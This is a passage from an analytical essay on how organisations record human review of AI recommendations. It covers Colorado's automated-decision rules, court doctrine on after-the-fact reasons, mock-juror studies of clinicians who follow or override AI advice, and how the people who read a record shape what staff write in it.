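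The US Chamber of Commerce made a stronger objection to the October draft, which presumed that a tool's output had influenced the decision if the reviewer had seen it and it was "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw also thought the rule would weaken the incentive to review decisions at all.

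Crenshaw is right that agreement can't show influence. The adopted wording that Staney quotes accepts disagreement as evidence against influence, so a manager who agrees with the score has one less way to rebut the presumption, even though agreement isn't a condition of it. But if the state presumed that reviewers were independent, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the manager had deferred to the score, using logs that only the employer holds and that may not show whether this happened. The current presumption puts the burden on the employer, which can improve the record.

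Consumer advocates thought the drafts too weak. EPIC, a US privacy group, called the October proposals a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked in her comment on Contestability for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. Her proposal would have come closest to requiring a decision record, but she noted that the department had not adopted it.

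Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations, and for an analysis of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups used the October hearing to press for more time to comply and to raise possible conflicts with existing laws.

### The hold on enforcement

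The rules were adopted but not yet final when Staney wrote on 3 December 2026, and the state can't enforce the act for now. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over an earlier version of the law. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the court's order of 27 April, which bars enforcement until 14 days after the judge decides xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the rules' final adoption. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, xAI's deadline is 17 December.

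Under the hold, the state also can't penalise or investigate alleged violations that occur on or before that fourteenth day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the act. Until 2030, he must first give the deployer 60 days to fix the problem if he considers a fix possible. An employer that keeps no evidence of its reviews therefore faces little immediate risk, but it can't create that evidence later for decisions it has already made.

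### User feedback in US health software

One of the US government's criteria for certifying patient-record software covers feedback on decision support. The software must let users give feedback and let selected staff export it with basic details such as the action taken and the date. The export must include the user's comments only "if applicable", so comments can be left blank. These requirements apply to the software's developer and don't require clinicians to explain anything.

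The feedback requirement also covers only "evidence-based" interventions, such as an alert that applies a published guideline. It does not cover predictive tools, which learn patterns from data and which the criterion treats as a separate category. A hospital could therefore have certified software that collects feedback on a simple allergy alert but not on an AI model that predicts sepsis.

The criterion has applied since January 2025, but its future is uncertain. In December 2025, the US health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove or revise more than half of the department's certification criteria and drop the "model card" requirements, under which developers describe how their AI tools work. The proposal doesn't affect certified software until the department issues a final rule, so a hospital that relies on the feedback fields should check the current text before it buys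 or replaces a system.

### Why courts distrust late reasons

Courts developed their own rules about reasons long before AI. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. Managers of a utility company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering how to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, relying on earlier court rulings about managers' duties.

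The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. In court, the Commission also defended the order by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider a reason that the Commission had not relied on in the order itself. Congress had entrusted the decision to the Commission, and judges who accepted a substitute reason might uphold a judgement that the Commission had never made. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

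The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). A man applied to the council for housing as a homeless person. The council refused and gave its reasons in a letter, as the law required. When he challenged the refusal, a council officer gave the court a substantially different reason. The court quashed the decision. It held that later evidence can clarify a stated reason, and in exceptional cases correct or add to it, but can't normally replace it. Applicants need the real reason to judge whether to challenge a decision, and the court thought that letting councils replace their reasons later would encourage sloppy decisions.

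Suppose the office's letter to the woman who made claim 4471 gives "income above limit" as the reason for refusal. In September, the office could probably explain which payslips it had used, but it could not expect a court to accept a new reason, such as that she had left a job voluntarily. In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court said that judges considering a late reason should ask whether it is consistent with the original one, how long the decision-maker took to give it, and whether there is a real risk that someone composed it to defend the decision. These checks can catch a reason that changes, but they can't catch a wrong reason that the office has given consistently from the start.

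US courts are reluctant to investigate whether the reason an official recorded at the time was the real one. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached his decision, comparing it with questioning a judge. Courts can make an exception when there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary had written that he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court called his stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. It would probably have accepted his memo if it had not seen those documents.

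### Records that could pass without a real review

The table shows how an organisation might still satisfy each rule, or appear to, even though the caseworker, who had eleven claims to clear before lunch, accepted the refusal without reading the file.

| Rule | A record that could pass | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | The output, the time and the model version | Screen timings, if the office keeps them |
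| EU AI Act, biometric matches | Two names beside a confirmed match | Two confirmations seconds apart |
| GDPR and UK law | A policy that trained staff review every recommendation | A court or regulator asking what the reviewer did |
| Colorado, rebuttal | Opened documents, five minutes on screen and a training certificate | Questioning the reviewer, or comparing her notes with the file |
| Colorado's August draft, human review | A justification that rewords the first refusal | New evidence from the applicant that it never mentions |
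| US health software | The action with a blank comment | A check of the patient's chart |
| Reasons in court | "Income above limit", written on the day | Internal messages, or payslips that contradict it |

The first and sixth of these records would comply fully, because neither rule requires any evidence of judgement. The GDPR, UK and Colorado rules depend on a real review, so a misleading record would only hide the failure to carry one out. The Colorado record would take the most effort to fake, because the caseworker would have to open the payslips and leave them on screen for a plausible time.

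The Colorado presumption also applies to each decision separately, so an employer that questioned its staff about a random sample of decisions would still need timings, records of which documents staff opened, or notes to defend any decision outside the sample.

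## Who reads the record, and how does that affect what is written?

When an employer needs notes to defend its decisions, staff have a reason to write whatever defends a decision best, which may not be the most accurate account of how they made it. If caseworker 17 accepted the refusal of claim 4471 without reading the payslips, "I did not check" is the most useful answer she can give the office, but it is also the one most likely to be used against her. A better form can't remove this conflict, because the conflict depends on who may read her answer and what they may do with it.

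### Good reasons for bad records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his colleagues tried to find out from patients' folders how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose whom to treat, but much of the information they wanted was missing. In a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), Garfinkel and Egon Bittner argued that the clinic had good organisational reasons for keeping "bad" records, so the gaps were not explained by carelessness and would not have been fixed by stricter supervision.

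Some of these reasons were practical. Writing took time away from patients, and staff had to collect facts for future uses that nobody could specify. They were also reporting on their own work to people who might judge it. But Garfinkel put most emphasis on the folder's purpose. Researchers needed the same facts about every patient so that they could count cases, while staff needed a folder from which they could later show, if asked, that they had treated this patient properly. Brief, ambiguous entries suit the staff's purpose, because a colleague who knows the clinic can fill in the rest to answer whatever question comes up.

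Garfinkel studied one clinic with paper files and did not measure how much each reason mattered. But his account fits the most common override reason in the Saudi hospitals, "Physician Approved Override", which is nearly useless to a researcher and very hard to fault.

In *Making Work Visible* (1995), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that descriptions of work are interpretations that serve particular interests, so making work visible can help or harm the people who do it. For example, if a caseworker's notes show that she often phones employers about odd payslips, her manager could use them to argue for more staff, or to forbid the calls because they slow her down. In a later lecture, *Practice and its Overflows* (2011), Suchman describes an airport control centre where a schedule both helps staff organise their work and prescribes how it should turn out. A list of reason codes can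 have the same double role, since it also shows staff which reasons the office considers acceptable.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Professionals who fear the record have some reason to. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advised a doctor whose decision then harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

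In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer receives either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI advice and treatment given | US public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose, doctor gave it | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
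| AI advised the standard dose, doctor gave another | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| AI advised another dose, doctor gave it | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| AI advised another dose, doctor gave the standard one | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The second and third rows describe the same treatment. Americans rated it about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and German doctors about 0.8 points, while the German public rated it almost the same either way. So a stored recommendation can change how people judge a treatment, even when the treatment and the harm are identical. The effect is modest, however. Every average is above the midpoint of 4, including those for the doctor who departed from both the AI and standard care.

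Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Participants considered a radiologist more culpable if an AI system had detected it. Penn State adds that, in the same team's earlier work, jurors were less likely to find against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, and that telling them the AI's error rate softened their view of the radiologist. A hospital could therefore give its staff some protection by storing the system's error rate with each output. Without it, a reader who sees one correct flag can't tell how many false ones came before.

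The order of work can also affect how a decision is judged. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result on screen, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she had also read it beforehand without the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. A hospital could use such a first reading in court only if it had recorded it, and more than half of the participants who were told of one still found against the radiologist.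 According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Writing in the record that the AI was at fault may not help the professional who used it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the blame for harm between the victim, the organisation that deployed an AI system, its user and the system itself. A third of them gave the system some of the blame. When told that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often shifted its share to the victim and the user.

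The people who made these judgements read a short scenario online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Penn State points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have few real verdicts for comparison. But professionals act on the risk they perceive. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten doctors about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. One expected to be asked in a lawsuit why they had rejected a recommendation and how well they knew the relevant guidelines, and was "a little concerned about how this data would be used". Most of the ten said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The experiments suggest that disregarding it could increase their risk.

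### Two written overrides

A general practitioner quoted in *Applying clinical guidelines in general practice* writes down his reasons whenever he departs from a guideline. If he takes a patient off aspirin because of a stomach ulcer, he also records that he knows this raises the risk of a blood clot. He says good records help protect him.

Suppose that software had recommended keeping the patient on aspirin, and the patient has a stroke six months later. Without the GP's note, the log would contain a warning about stroke, an override and then a stroke. The note lets another doctor confirm the ulcer from the chart and see that the GP weighed one danger against another. It protects him because it records a fact that was true at the time and shows that he foresaw the risk and accepted it for a reason.

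An equally honest note could leave the radiologist in the brain-scan case worse off. Suppose she had written, "AI flags a bleed. Probably an artefact, but the image is blurred and I'm not certain." The patient's lawyer would ask why she didn't resolve her doubt by repeating the scan or calling a colleague before the patient received the drug. If she had written "No bleeding seen", the flag would still be on file, but nobody could prove that she had doubts. Some jurors might respect the candour of the first note. None of the experiments varied what the doctor wrote, so the size of the penalty for admitting doubt is a guess.

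Her doubt would have protected her if she had acted on it and recorded that she had, for instance by writing "so I asked for a second reading". Staff who understand this may seek more second opinions, which is often good for patients. They may also learn to leave out any doubt they don't have time to resolve. The record would then omit that blurred images cause trouble, which is what an engineer or a new radiologist would most want to know.

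Deleting the AI's output is not a simple solution. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, where any later reader will see them. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### Writing for several readers at once

The best evidence on how readers affect what is written in a record comes from health services that began letting patients read their notes online. In *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of the effects. In the studies that surveyed clinicians about candour, 15% to 52% said they had become less candid. Some left out tentative diagnoses, worries and gut feelings that could have helped the next clinician. A few kept "shadow records", private notes outside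 the official file.

Clinicians wrote not only for the patient but also for colleagues, insurers and billing staff, and for relatives who might read the notes without their knowledge. Fear of complaints also shaped the wording. In *What do primary care staff think about patients accessing electronic health records?*, a GP explained that staff may record a "difficult consultation" in which the patient had many things to discuss, so that, in case of a complaint, the file shows they tried their best and could not engage with the patient.

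Self-reports probably exaggerate the change in some cases and miss it in others. Only eight of the 42 studies analysed the notes themselves, and their results conflict. Two found that notes became harder to read, and another found they became easier. In one of the eight, "distress" and "concerning for" became rarer and "improving" more common, though other changes over the same period could have contributed. Some clinicians reported no change because they had always written with respect, and in one study the adjustments faded with time. Doctors also expected more change than they later reported. *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* cites a survey of 116 US doctors in which 67% expected to be less candid, but a year after access began, only 49% said they were.

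Managers, claimants and courts may all read the log, and one way to satisfy them all is to reuse a sentence that has already passed an audit. If "Payslips reviewed, income above limit" passed last month, a caseworker takes a small risk by writing anything else. The office could count how many reasons are word-for-word the same, but many refusals do have the same ground, so a high count would not prove that caseworkers had stopped thinking.

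Courts can reduce the pressure to write defensively by how they read notes. Alexi's *What is the current state of the law on the judicial treatment* quotes a Canadian judge who said that a treating doctor is not a scribe preparing for a legal battle over "every absent word". A caseworker can't count on a judge reading their notes the same way.

### When managers rank staff by their records

Staff also write differently if their answers feed into a performance score. Hotline workers in Allegheny County sometimes accepted a risk score they disagreed with because managers counted overrides. A count of "I did not check" answers would be an even more direct threat.

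Ranking people by such a count would also be misleading, because some would admit to more of their skipped checks than others. Suppose one caseworker skips the check on 10% of her claims and always admits it, so her reported share is 10%. A colleague skips it on 40% of his and admits to a fifth of those, so his reported share is 8%. A manager who ranked them by their answers would put him first, although he is less careful and less honest, and she would soon learn to report fewer of her skipped checks.

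Organisations often find new uses for data after people have recorded it. In *The Work of Reuse*, Pine, Wolf and Mazmanian studied how staff record birth certificate data that others later use to measure the performance of health services. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* describes the patient's file as a place where stories about patients and about organisations meet. A caseworker who writes about a claim is also providing material for a later account of her team. A promise that binds only her current managers therefore gives her limited protection.

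### What the claimant needs

The woman who made claim 4471 has a stronger interest in an honest record than anyone else. She can't contest "income above limit" unless she knows which payslips the office used and what income it calculated. If nobody read the payslips, that could be her best argument on appeal.

People are worse off without such records. *Physician factors associated with medical errors in Norwegian primary care emergency services* found a medical error in 53.2% of patients' complaints. The researchers would not conclude that the remaining complaints were unfounded, because sparse notes left many cases undecided and could have hidden poor care. Some patients respond by making their own records. *Patients Covertly Recording Clinical Encounters* analysed online posts by people who secretly recorded their doctors or defended doing so. Many had lost trust in the health system,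 and one complained that nobody was ever held accountable and that there was "no proof".

Meier-Diedrich and colleagues discuss two philosophers who doubt that openness produces truth. Onora O'Neill argues that people who must publish their reasons write reasons fit for publication, which can encourage deception. Thi Nguyen adds that experts under this pressure may give up judgements that outsiders would not understand. Their argument is strongest for hunches and doubts, and much weaker for the payslip dates and the income figure, which the caseworker can disclose without revealing her thoughts and the claimant can check.

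### Keeping learning apart from blame

Aviation has kept error reporting separate from discipline for half a century. In 1975, the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports in 1976, and it removes names before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA has since received well over a million reports, which suggests that the protection works, although there is no comparison group to establish how many reports pilots would have made without it.

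However, nobody can calculate an incident rate from voluntary reports, because ten reports of a misread altitude could come from ten incidents or a thousand. Removing names also removes details that an injured passenger might need. The closest equivalent for the benefits office would be for an outside body, such as a university, to hold the caseworkers' answers and pass on only the patterns in them.

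Hospitals rely on legal protection instead. Most US states bar patients who sue from obtaining what a peer-review committee said about the care a colleague gave, and a 2005 federal law protects reports that hospitals send to approved safety organisations. The court can still obtain the patient's own chart, but these laws keep the frankest assessment of what went wrong from the patient who was harmed.

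Whether secrecy makes people write more frankly is disputed. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to give universities a similar privilege for the files in which professors assess a colleague for a permanent post. The Court considered the feared loss of candour speculative and noted that the files might hold the only evidence of discrimination. The surveys of doctors partly support this fear, since about half of one group reported writing less candidly.

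An office can't always provide such protection just by promising it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A caseworker's note about claim 4471 is probably the claimant's personal data too, so the claimant might be able to demand a copy.

Deleting notes after a fixed time limits how long anyone can use them against the writer. The argument for deletion is mostly inferred from the reasons people write defensively, and deletion harms people who discover a mistake late. It can also hurt the organisation in court, because courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve information within its control (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). An office should therefore fix in advance a deletion date that falls after the deadline for appeals, and suspend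 deletion for any claim in dispute.

Reporting by group lets managers see a problem without seeing whose it is. It loses little accuracy, since monthly figures for one caseworker are mostly noise. But an average can hide a dangerous outlier. If nine members of a team skip the check on 10% of claims and the tenth skips it on all of them, the team's average is 19%, the same as if everyone skipped it on 19%.

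Averages can also leak. Suppose the tenth caseworker goes on leave, the other nine carry on as before, and the next monthly average is 10%. If all ten normally handle equal numbers of claims, her manager can work out her figure:

10 × 19% − 9 × 10% = 100%

Publishing quarterly figures that combine several teams would make this harder, and would also delay the discovery that one person had stopped reading claims.

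The benefits office could give different readers different parts of the record. The claimant would be told which documents were used, the figure reached and the part the AI system played. The caseworker's sampled answers would go to the outside body, under the promise that she would not be penalised for them. If an answer or a colleague's check revealed a mistake in a claim, the office would have to correct the decision and tell the claimant what was wrong, without passing on the caseworker's words. That would protect the claimant in the one claim in ten that a colleague checks, but in the rest a caseworker could still send a letter listing three payslips she had not read.
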